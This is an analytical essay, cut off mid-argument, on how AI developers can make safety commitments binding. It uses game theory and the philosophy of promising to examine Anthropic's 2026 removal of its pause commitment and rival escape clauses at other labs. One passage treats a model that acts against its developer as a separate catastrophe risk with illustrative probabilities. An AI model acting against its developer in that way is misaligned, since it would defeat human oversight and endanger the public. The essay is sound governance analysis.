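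A waiting period between publishing a new version of the rules and putting it into effect would give staff, customers and regulators time to object. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, describes a similar effect in countries that use the US dollar as their currency. A government there could reintroduce its own currency, but the process would be so slow and public that prices would adjust before it could surprise anyone. For AI developers, the length of the wait is hard to choose. A two-week wait could have ended within the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release, while a 90-day wait would have outlasted the whole episode. A patient company can get around a waiting period of any length by starting the process early. The wait would also delay good corrections, unless it applied only to changes that loosen the rules.

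None of these measures changes who judges whether a revision is justified. Requiring approval from people with no stake in the release would reduce the effect of commercial pressure on the decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a right to be consulted but no veto. Independent approvers would still depend on the company for information and might be appointed by it. Because they would lose nothing from a delay, they might also be too cautious.

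Requiring independent approval for changes can protect a rule even if the approvers care little about its purpose. In Lohmann's account of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, regional governments paid little attention to inflation but defended their power to appoint most of the bank's council. Their resistance made it slow and politically difficult for the central government to change the bank, though it succeeded in 1957 and 1992. For a safety framework, the approvers might be insurers or large customers, who have their own reasons to want the rules to stay the same.

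A developer could also permit exceptions but attach a penalty to granting them, so that the rules give way only in emergencies. Lohmann analysed this design for monetary policy in 1992. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss or override the banker, though using that power would harm the government politically. In normal times the harm would outweigh the benefit, so the banker decides. In an extreme crisis the government would step in anyway, so the banker, foreseeing this, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

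An AI company could let its safety officer block a release, and let the chief executive overrule the officer only by publishing the reasons and giving up that year's bonus. The officer would insist on the rule in ordinary disputes but yield when the case for release was overwhelming. This design would deter the chief executive from breaking the rule for small commercial gains, but not for gains worth more to them than the penalty. It would also help little if the chief executive could appoint a compliant officer.

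Obstfeld (1991) argues in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* that the penalty for departing from a rule must fall on the decision-maker without falling on everyone else. His example is a cut to the decision-maker's salary, with the money going to the government budget. A company that punished itself by cutting its safety research would instead harm everyone else and spare its decision-makers.

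Obstfeld also found that even a penalty of the right size can leave a country worse off than a permanently fixed exchange rate. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raise unemployment and make devaluation more tempting. Similarly, if Larch's staff expect an exception, they may build fewer safeguards, which would make the exception harder for the company to refuse by the autumn.

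The penalty for making an exception may also come from an audience's reaction. In Lohmann's theory, voters can punish a government severely but cannot easily tell a justified departure from its commitments from an unjustified one. Specialists can tell the difference and forgive justified departures, but they have less power to punish. She therefore favours institutions that answer to several audiences. The Anthropic employees who receive the company's unredacted Risk Reports are a small, informed audience, but a wider public would struggle to judge the same evidence. Karnofsky expects that if a developer openly invoked an exception in today's conditions, nobody would be concerned or do anything. If he is right, the audience would impose almost no penalty, and the company would have to write one into the rule.

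Each of these designs controls changes to the text of the rules or openly declared exceptions to them. A developer can often get the same result by reinterpreting the text, which at Anthropic needs no board vote. The harder the rules are to revise, the more attractive reinterpretation will be. To close this loophole, the company would have to apply its procedure for revisions to any new interpretation that allows a release the old one would have stopped.

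## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer with strict safety rules may be the only one following any. If a rival sells an equally capable model without safeguards, the strict developer can lose customers and influence by delaying its own, while the public becomes little safer. Several developers have therefore made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this problem as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

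### Unilateral, conditional and matching commitments

A unilateral commitment applies whatever other developers do. A conditional commitment applies only while rivals behave in a certain way. It may take effect when they show restraint, or lapse under an escape clause when they don't. A matching commitment ties a developer's level of safeguards to its rivals' level.

Which of these helps depends on what the rival wants. Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, has one competitor, Alder. Each can either restrain itself, holding back a model until the safeguards are ready, or race ahead without them. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the two developers in three situations, with Larch's value first.

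| Outcome | Both want joint restraint | Prisoner's dilemma | Alder wants a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Only Larch restrains itself | 0, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Only Alder restrains itself | 3, 0 | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |

When both want joint restraint, the only obstacle is mistrust. Each would rather race than be the only one to hold back, so if each expects the other to race, both race and get 2. A unilateral promise from Larch to hold back solves this if Alder believes it, because Alder then gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. A promise to hold back if Alder does works equally well.

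In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If Larch promises to hold back whatever Alder does, Alder races and gets a payoff of 5, while Larch gets 0. A promise to hold back only if Alder does too works better, because Alder must then choose between joint restraint, worth 4, and a joint race, worth 2. But once Alder has held back, Larch could get 5 by breaking its promise. The conditional promise therefore works only if Alder trusts Larch to keep it even when Larch would gain by breaking it.

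If Alder prefers a joint race to joint restraint, no promise from Larch will change Alder's mind. Larch gets a payoff of 0 if it makes a unilateral promise and 2 if it makes a conditional one. Only something that changes Alder's own payoffs would help, such as a law or convincing evidence of the danger.

With these figures a conditional promise never does worse than a unilateral one, but that assumes Larch can see what Alder is doing. Suppose there is a probability *p* that Alder wants joint restraint, and otherwise it wants a race. If it does want restraint, it can prove that it is holding back with probability *v*. Without proof Larch races, and Alder, foreseeing this, races too. The unilateral promise is worth 4*p* to Larch and the conditional one 2 + 2*pv*, so the unilateral promise is better when

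*p* > 1 / (2 − *v*).

If Alder could prove its restraint half the time, Larch should promise unilaterally when it is more than two-thirds sure that Alder would follow. If Alder could always prove its restraint, Larch should make its promise conditional, however sure it is that Alder would follow. The table also covers only the two developers, although the public may bear most of the harm from a race.

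Matching has a different weakness, which is that it can preserve a good standard but cannot establish one. If Larch and Alder each promise to match the other's filters, both can keep their promises with excellent filters or with none. With several rivals, Larch must also specify which of them it will match. If it promises strong safeguards only when all its rivals have them, a single rival without them releases Larch from its promise. If three rivals are each independently 70 per cent likely to have strong safeguards, the chance that all three do is only 34 per cent.

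### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Anthropic and Karnofsky give different accounts of the situation that led to the February rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", which suggests that developers would be better off if they all held back. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, doesn't see the race as a coordination problem and strongly believes the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for it. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning.

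Even if Karnofsky is right about those companies, they could still be in a prisoner's dilemma, because there too Alder would take advantage if Larch held back alone. If they would prefer a joint race to joint restraint, however, conditional promises will achieve little, and restraint has to come from governments. Outsiders cannot check which they prefer, because Karnofsky chose not to name the companies. He accepts that society cannot leave the matter to them.

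Some people outside Anthropic agree with him. The researcher davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns were a good idea in 2024, when they might have been first steps towards an international agreement, but that by 2026 racing had become the right move. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes davidad and objects that endorsing the logic of a race makes other developers less willing to make sacrifices and encourages those who wanted to go ahead anyway. In terms of the table, a developer that announces that cooperation is impossible may lead a rival to race when it would otherwise have held back.

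Whether rivals follow probably depends on the safeguard. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have built classifiers against biological weapons like the ones it built for ASL-3. These measures let companies keep selling their models, so their adoption does not show that rivals would join a year-long pause.

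### How the pause commitment changed

Anthropic wrote in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the required safety procedures. Scaling here means training more capable models, so the commitment covered development as well as release.

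The same version contained a narrow exception, quoted by GovAI, that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation in which a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and in which AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with weaker filters would not have qualified.

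METR proposed a broader escape clause in 2023, when it introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies with Karnofsky's help. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that other developers' scaling posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to make clear that the catastrophic risk was immediate and that its own systems were part of it.

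METR's clause allowed a company to continue but required it to raise the alarm, so that it could not use the clause quietly. Karnofsky now thinks the language was based on overestimates of how much evidence tests would provide and how willing policymakers would be to act on it. He would tone down the words about unacceptable and immediate risk, though he still believes responsible developers should not slow down while others carry on.

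Anthropic widened its exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception no longer required a clearly bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. According to thezvi's paraphrase, the rival's conduct still had to pose a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. METR's model clause, by contrast, required a developer to try lobbying before it relaxed its safeguards.

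Anthropic still described the policy as a whole in much firmer terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and puts the exception in a footnote. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped both this description and the promise to pause. GovAI points out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to implement the safeguards it still promises unconditionally.

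### What replaced the pause

Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and replaced its commitment to pause with three measures: Risk Reports, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and promises that depend on what rivals do. None of these works the way the old commitment did.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small because other developers' models are similarly dangerous. If it judges the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When a report relies heavily on this argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it.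 Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

These rules preserve much of METR's duty to raise the alarm. But a developer that raised the alarm under METR's clause was admitting that it had departed from its normal rule, whereas a developer under version 3.0 does so in a regular report and can still be following its policy. GovAI expects that a report that concedes unacceptable risk but defends deployment would attract less scrutiny than a broken promise to pause.

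The Roadmap is meant to replace the pressure that the threat of a pause put on staff. Its goals include finding unconventional ways to protect models against the best-resourced attackers, and keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for threats. Another is an internal process that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty programme. Before including a goal, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked the people who would do the work whether it was feasible, and tried to imagine situations in which they would regret committing to it.

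The promises that depend on competitors are in an appendix. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

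These promises reverse the old default. GovAI explains that Anthropic previously started from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if rivals fell short. It now starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Under the old wording, Anthropic needed grounds for believing that a rival lacked equivalent protections before it could relax its own. Now it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about rivals, so it can continue without that evidence.

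Such ignorance is likely to be common. Anthropic warns that it will often not have enough information to know whether a promise applies. Karnofsky says it is very hard to learn about competitors' safeguards, or about models they use only internally. He opposed a rule that would make Anthropic pause unless it had evidence about competitors, because the rule could force a costly pause that nobody thought wise. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both small.

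The promise about a lead may require little, even of a company that has met the research threshold. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it crosses that threshold, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Even if that satisfies half of the condition, the promise takes effect only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Rivals have little reason to provide that evidence, and a company that wants to keep going has little reason to look for it.

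Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not restore the general promise to pause, but it adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic has therefore not ruled out pausing on its own, but it has committed only to considering it. The new rules on outside review are firmer. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about external reviewers, but the Trust must now approve them and can also request an external review of a Risk Report.

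### Rival clauses at other developers

OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

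OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's second version in one respect, because it requires a rival's model to exist, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was on track to pass a threshold. It also sets a minimum, which can be very low. If Larch's filters stop 99 attacks in 100 and Alder's stop 40, Larch could lower its standard to 41 and still offer more protection than Alder. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully rise prevents this, and OpenAI decides whether an adjustment meets that requirement.

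Google DeepMind stated its condition more generally. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers use them, and that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others would have to do so, or what it would do if they refused.

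Meta built a comparison with existing technology into its threshold. In its first framework, from 2025, a model reached the most serious level only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the attack possible, Meta's model might not reach that level. Meta would then need no escape clause, because its commitment would never take effect. Such a built-in exemption is harder for outsiders to notice than an announced exception.

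### The collective-action argument

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The full argument for dropping the pause commitment, including the parts Karnofsky supplies, runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
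2. If Anthropic paused, others would continue with weaker safeguards.
3. During the pause, Anthropic would lose much of its ability to make AI safer.
4. The pause would not persuade governments or rivals to act.
5. So a pause by Anthropic alone could easily make the world less safe.
6. An escape clause would not deal with this problem adequately.
7. So Anthropic should not keep its commitment to pause.

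Overall risk depends on every developer, but how much one developer adds depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist looking for advice will choose the least protected model that is good enough, so a second, better protected model may add almost no risk. A model that acts against its developer is a separate source of danger. Suppose Larch's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in this way and Alder's has a 5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9 per cent. If Larch paused and Alder's risk stayed the same, the chance would fall to 5 per cent.

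A developer with the most capable model can also less easily claim that its marginal risk is small, since no one else yet offers the same capabilities. thezvi objects that the old clause applied when a rival had reached a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach one first.

Anthropic wrote that the situation it described, in which rivals carry on with weak safeguards, "has not yet arisen", but it thought this likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was less tentative. He told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). OpenAI's treatment of Astra later in 2026 is mixed evidence on how rivals would behave. OpenAI slowed the model's development and accepted a substantial cost,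 but released it within four weeks of the first warning. A rival may therefore adopt expensive safeguards but be unwilling to stop for long.

Every developer can also make the same prediction about the others. If each continues because it expects the rest to continue, the prediction will come true even if all of them would prefer to stop. A developer that keeps up with its least careful rival to prevent that rival from leading also has to take many of the same risks. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic remaining noticeably safer than its competitors while moving about as fast.

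The case for continuing depends more than it may seem to on the claim that a pause would reduce Anthropic's ability to make AI safer. In the example, Larch adds about 2 percentage points of risk by continuing. For continuing to be safer than pausing, Larch's presence at the frontier would have to lower Alder's risk from 5 per cent to about 3.1 per cent, through shared research, influence on policy or pressure to match its safeguards. Anthropic can cite the frameworks and classifiers that others adopted after it did, but it has published no estimate of how much risk these removed. The length of the pause also matters, since a company would probably keep most of its researchers and influence if it stopped for a month but might not if it stopped for three years.

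People disagree most about whether a pause would persuade anyone. GovAI argues that a pause would be a credible signal of danger because it would hurt the company that paused, and that it might prompt governments to solve the collective-action problem. Karnofsky expects a lone pause to look like a false alarm in the present political climate, and thinks it would also help Anthropic's rivals recruit staff and raise money. He adds that the leader of a race can most credibly propose a draw, and a company that pauses may lose its lead.

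Karnofsky's view is plausible while the evidence of danger is disputed, but he treats political will as mostly outside Anthropic's control. In a comment that thezvi quotes, I. M. J. McInnis replies that developers help create that will, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often dismissed the idea of a pause. GovAI makes a milder version of this complaint. If only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it had by early 2026.

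Karnofsky allows that a unilateral pause could be the right choice in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document. He is unwilling to commit to pausing in those circumstances because they depend on things he cannot define precisely in advance, like the political environment and who would find the evidence convincing. The argument shows that an unconditional promise to pause would sometimes require the wrong action, but not that pausing alone would always be wrong.

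Anthropic's old policy already had an escape clause, and Karnofsky considered keeping that policy until the company needed the clause. He does not think this would have been obviously wrong, but he gives two reasons against it. Staff would have had two incompatible sets of goals, one chosen because it was achievable and the other because it would make risk very low. He also feared that if Anthropic invoked the clause and nobody reacted, other developers would conclude that they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

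GovAI adds that a company relying on the clause would have an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small, even when it wasn't. This is true, but a company with no pause commitment has a similar incentive when it justifies a risky release in a Risk Report. The requirement for board and Trust approval may restrain that company, but Anthropic could have attached the same requirement to the old clause.

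There is therefore a strong case for replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one, particularly for safeguards that one company cannot build alone, but a weaker case for the conditions Anthropic chose. It could have kept a promise to pause, with an exception for when it had good evidence that rivals were continuing without equivalent safeguards, and required a public warning and board approval whenever it used the exception. Karnofsky objects that this might still force a pause nobody thought wise if rivals were secretive enough. GovAI suggests smaller unconditional promises that avoid this problem, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's safety goals.

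### What people believed Anthropic had promised

Even people who accept this reasoning may think Anthropic had promised something firmer. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports work on AI safety, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to one so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Habryka, employees also said they were aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it. When he pressed them about an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, he says, they presented the policy as the explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

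Much of Habryka's evidence consists of private conversations, but thezvi also reproduces a public exchange. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing, and called such complaints lazy. He also said there was a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause, which suggests he took them seriously.

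After the February 2026 rewrite, Hubinger said people had misread his comment, which claimed only that the text stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He also accepted that people should now put less faith in the strategy behind such policies, since it depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thought very unlikely. Habryka answered that the most important condition for a pause had turned out to be whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, and that the text had not mentioned this.

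Hubinger's later reading fits the words he defended, since the 2023 text did specify when a pause was due. It fits the critic's question less well, because asking when a company would *actually* pause means asking what it will do as well as what it has written. A reader who saw Hubinger dismiss that question would reasonably have concluded that the company expected to follow the text. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks the problem was real but considers this exchange a poor example of it.

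Thomas's account is the most useful evidence because he supports the new policy but concedes much of the criticism. He says that much of the first version's wording, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault. He also says that none of the versions made clear what "commitment" meant in a document that Anthropic expected to amend.

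Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, asked whether Anthropic had used the firmer impression to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter rules. Thomas expected that Anthropic had used it to dismiss critics. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the claim about regulation because he saw the policy as a way to show that if-then rules worked, so that governments could adopt them. He declined to comment on fundraising.

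Karnofsky's defence is that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy and always included language about rivals who did not share its commitments. His 2024 primer supports this, since it recommended an escape clause, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was consistent in their conversations. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He suspects there is some truth in the claim that people relied on that impression, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it.

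Critics reply that a right to revise a policy does not cover every revision. They expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between a threshold and a pause, which they considered the point of the policy. Karnofsky never shared that expectation, because he had worked on other projects that changed almost beyond recognition and assumed that a completely new kind of risk policy would change just as much.

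### Whether an impression can amount to a promise

The dispute depends partly on whether a company can owe people something because of a belief it let them keep. Suppose Larch's recruiters tell an engineer that the company will stop training if its filters fail. A footnote in the written policy allows exceptions, and another page says the board may change the text. The engineer turns down another job to join. Larch's managers know what the recruiters are saying and don't correct it, because it helps them hire.

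Larch could argue that it promised only what was in the text, and that the engineer should have read it. This is a reasonable defence against someone who expected the rule to last forever. It is less convincing if the engineer expected only that Larch would keep the rule when following it became burdensome, because companies make such rules mainly for that situation. A reader cannot tell from a general right to amend the text that the company may remove the central promise because it has become burdensome.

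It also matters that Larch's managers knew what people believed, since the company benefited from the belief and could have corrected it with a single sentence. This gives the engineer a fair complaint, whether we call it a broken promise or a failure to correct a false belief. But a company is not responsible for every hopeful reading of its policies, and one employee's careless remark does not commit it.

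Anthropic's case resembles Larch's in several respects. Its policy stated the commitment firmly at the front and put the exception in a footnote. Senior employees repeated the firm version, and the company benefited at least somewhat in recruitment. There is better evidence of what employees said than of how people acted on it, so it is easier to show that people were given the impression of a firm commitment than that they were harmed by relying on it.

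The complaint is stronger for anyone who joined late, because of the timing. Thomas says that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month. Yet the version Anthropic published in May 2025 still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could not have announced the change before deciding on it, and thezvi reports that the board approved it only shortly before its release. But Anthropic could have told readers that the promise was under review, and put the exception for rivals next to the promise instead of in a footnote.

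## Whether to keep a commitment that now seems unwise

Anthropic let people believe it had made a firm commitment to pause. It may have owed them something as a result, and may still have been right to drop the commitment. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone should keep a promise that now seems likely to do more harm than good. The answer depends partly on why the promise seems unwise.

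### Three meanings of "unwise"

Larch, the imaginary developer, has a rule about nerve agents that forbids release until the filters stop 99 out of 100 attacks. If Larch's managers later call this rule unwise, they could mean three different things.

They might mean that the rule was badly written from the start. For example, the standard test might count ordinary questions about pesticides as attacks, so a filter can pass only by blocking farmers' questions. Larch should then correct the test for every model as soon as its staff notice the mistake.

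They might mean that the world has changed. Suppose every hospital now stocks a cheap antidote to most nerve agents. The rule was sensible when Larch wrote it, but the danger has shrunk. Larch may relax the rule for the agents the antidote treats, but not for the others.

Or they might mean that the rule has become expensive to follow. Alder, Larch's rival, is about to launch a model, and a three-month delay would lose Larch a fifth of its customers. The danger is as great as before, and the filters are as useful. Larch should keep the rule, because it wrote the rule for situations like this one, when it would be tempted to skip a precaution to avoid losing business.

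Managers who dislike the cost can easily describe it as a different problem, saying that a rule that loses so many customers must have been badly designed, or that Alder's launch has changed the world. Two questions help to expose this: would the objection have been just as good on the day Larch adopted the rule, and would it still be good if following the rule cost Larch nothing? For the complaint about pesticides, the answer to both is yes. For the complaint about the antidote, the answer is no to the first and yes to the second, as one would expect when the world has really changed. For the complaint about lost customers, the answer to the second is no.

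People at Anthropic gave explanations of all three kinds for the February 2026 rewrite. Karnofsky wrote that it was mainly about correcting design flaws, and that a recent loss of hope for regulation had not prompted it. If he is right, Anthropic made a drafting mistake and should answer for it. Sam Bowman, whom thezvi quotes, said the company had misjudged the political environment of 2026, which would mean it made a reasonable bet that failed. Jared Kaplan pointed to competition. His explanation is the least sufficient by itself, since people wanted a commitment mainly because they expected competition.

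### Reasons that a promise excludes

People usually make decisions by weighing the considerations on each side. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that promises change which of these considerations a person may act on. *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought* (Kiesewetter 2024) quotes Raz's example of Colin, who promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education only by considering the boy's interests. Colin would love to quit his job and write a book, but he could not if he had to pay school fees. Without the promise, this might tip the balance towards a free school. The book matters just as much after the promise, but Colin now has what Raz called an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to base his decision on it.

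Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, traces how Raz came to explain promises in this way. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it.
2. So the person who made it no longer has the authority to decide whether keeping it still serves the other's interests.
3. This allows the other person to rely on the promise in ways that would otherwise be unwise, which is what makes promises valuable.
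4. That assurance would disappear if the person who made the promise could weigh their own interests afresh when the time came.
5. So a promise both adds a reason to do the promised act and excludes some of the reasons against it.

Someone who has made a promise should set aside reasons of convenience and self-interest, but not reasons of justice. Colin might have to give up his book to keep his promise, but he must not kidnap someone to pay the fees. Similarly, when Larch's managers decide whether to keep their promise, they should disregard the customers they would lose but still consider any danger to other people.

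For an AI company, the same fact can provide both a reason that a promise excludes and one that it doesn't. Anthropic argued that a company that fell behind would lose its ability to do useful safety research. On Anthropic's view, then, falling behind harms public safety as well as the company's business, and a promise would exclude only the commercial loss as a reason for breaking it. The company's leaders would find it very hard to consider the harm to safety without being influenced by the commercial loss.

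It is also unclear who could release a developer from its promise. Colin can ask his wife, but a developer that has made a promise to the public has no single person to ask. Its board cannot release it, because the board speaks for the company that made the promise. Employees, a regulator or an independent trust might speak for some of the people concerned, and a developer that consulted them would at least not be releasing itself.

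Raz's argument still has some force if a developer says it only adopted a policy and never promised anything. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, quotes his claim that exclusionary reasons are also crucial to understanding decisions, orders and certain rules. A company that has decided how to handle a danger has some reason not to reopen the question at every launch, whether or not it owes this to anyone.

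Kiesewetter argues that people should never act against the full balance of their reasons. He points out that someone can do what a reason favours without being motivated by it. If Colin can choose the free school without doing so for the sake of his book, the exclusion affects his motives but not which school he should choose. If he cannot, Kiesewetter argues, the weightier reasons defeat the exclusionary one. On this view, Larch's promise is still a reason to delay, but Larch should release the model if all its reasons taken together favour release. This is a problem for Larch because the people weighing those reasons want to release the model.

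### The point of a promise

In *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?*, Raz (2012) worried about how a promise can bind whatever its content. Faggion illustrates the problem with Raz's story of a young man who promises his father that he will never smoke. The father doesn't care whether his son smokes, and accepts the promise only to strengthen his son's resolve. If the son later decides to smoke and the father insists on the promise, it is hard to see whom the son would wrong by smoking.

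Riedener and Schwind suggest in *The Point of Promises* that a promise gets its force from its "point", the reason the speaker communicates for keeping it, which must concern the other person's good. On this view, if a violinist promises her neighbour not to play on Sundays, her duty weakens as he goes deaf. Someone who promises to wear a red jacket so that a friend can find her in a crowd may wear a yellow coat instead, as long as it is just as easy to see and she tells him in time.

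A substitute for a promised act counts as keeping the promise only if it clearly serves the promise's purpose at least as well. Suppose Alice promises to meet Brandon at a pub because he has had a bad week. She may not send him records instead, even if they might cheer him up as much, because an evening of company and an evening of music are different kinds of good, and Brandon could reasonably prefer either.

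By this standard, Anthropic could replace one security measure with a better one and still keep its promise, but it could not keep a promise to pause by publishing Risk Reports. The reports would inform people about a danger that a pause would prevent, so someone who wanted a pause could reasonably refuse them as a substitute. Publishing them may still be part of what Anthropic owes for dropping the commitment.

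### The expectations a developer creates

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon explains promises by the expectations they create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) gives his principle in full. Put simply, suppose Larch deliberately leads an engineer to expect that it will delay unsafe models unless she agrees otherwise. It does so to give her the assurance it knows she wants, and both sides understand all this. Larch must then delay unsafe models unless she consents or it has a "special justification".

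Scanlon's other principles about misleading people are less demanding. As Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains, they let someone who has raised an expectation warn the other person or compensate them for their losses instead of doing what was expected. Only the principle about promises requires people to do what they said they would, and it applies even if the other person did nothing differently because of the promise. In Scanlon's example, a man asks a friend to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The assurance is valuable to the man even though it doesn't change his plans.

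Some philosophers think a promise never requires more than a timely warning that it won't be kept. If they are right, Anthropic did much of its duty by announcing the change before it declared either of its higher thresholds crossed. But the warning came too late for anyone who had already taken a job because of the old policy. If Scanlon is right, a warning is not enough even for people who can still change their plans, and Anthropic also needs a special justification. His principle does not specify what would qualify, but it puts the burden of proof on the company.

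Scanlon's approach has an awkward consequence in the case he calls the profligate pal, a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If the duty to keep a promise depends on others expecting it to be kept, the friend seems to have no duty to keep this one. A developer could likewise owe less each time it broke a commitment. Raz's account avoids this problem because the duty comes from making the promise, whether or not anyone believes it.

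### Resolutions made against temptation

A company can have reason to keep a rule even if nobody else relied on it. Richard Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) concerns resolutions, intentions people form to resist desires they expect to have later. Someone who resolves on Sunday to run every morning expects to want to stay in bed.

Holton observes that temptation tends to change people's judgement as well as their desires. On a cold Tuesday, the runner may sincerely believe that missing one run would do no harm. If she reconsiders, she will probably decide to stay in bed and think the decision reasonable. It is therefore rational for her not to reconsider. Going for the run after concluding that she should stay in bed would be much harder to defend.

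She should reconsider if something happens that the resolution was not meant to withstand, such as a twisted ankle. A developer can make the same distinction. When Larch wrote its rule, it could predict that a rival would be about to launch, investors would be impatient and its own engineers would feel sure the model was safe. None of these is a reason to reopen the question, but a discovery that the filters block farmers is one.

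The analogy is weaker when a company has learned more since making its commitment. The runner learned nothing new about running between Sunday and Tuesday, but companies know much more about testing models now than when they wrote the first safety frameworks. Holton's argument therefore supports resisting predictable pressure, but not ignoring what a company has learned.

### The charge of rule worship

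J. J. C. Smart made the classic case against keeping a rule that does harm in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). His target was the view that people should follow the rules with the best general results, even when breaking one would clearly be better. The argument has four steps:

1. What justifies a rule is that following it generally has good results.
2. In this case, breaking it would have better results.
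3. The person deciding knows this and has complete confidence in the impartiality of the calculation.
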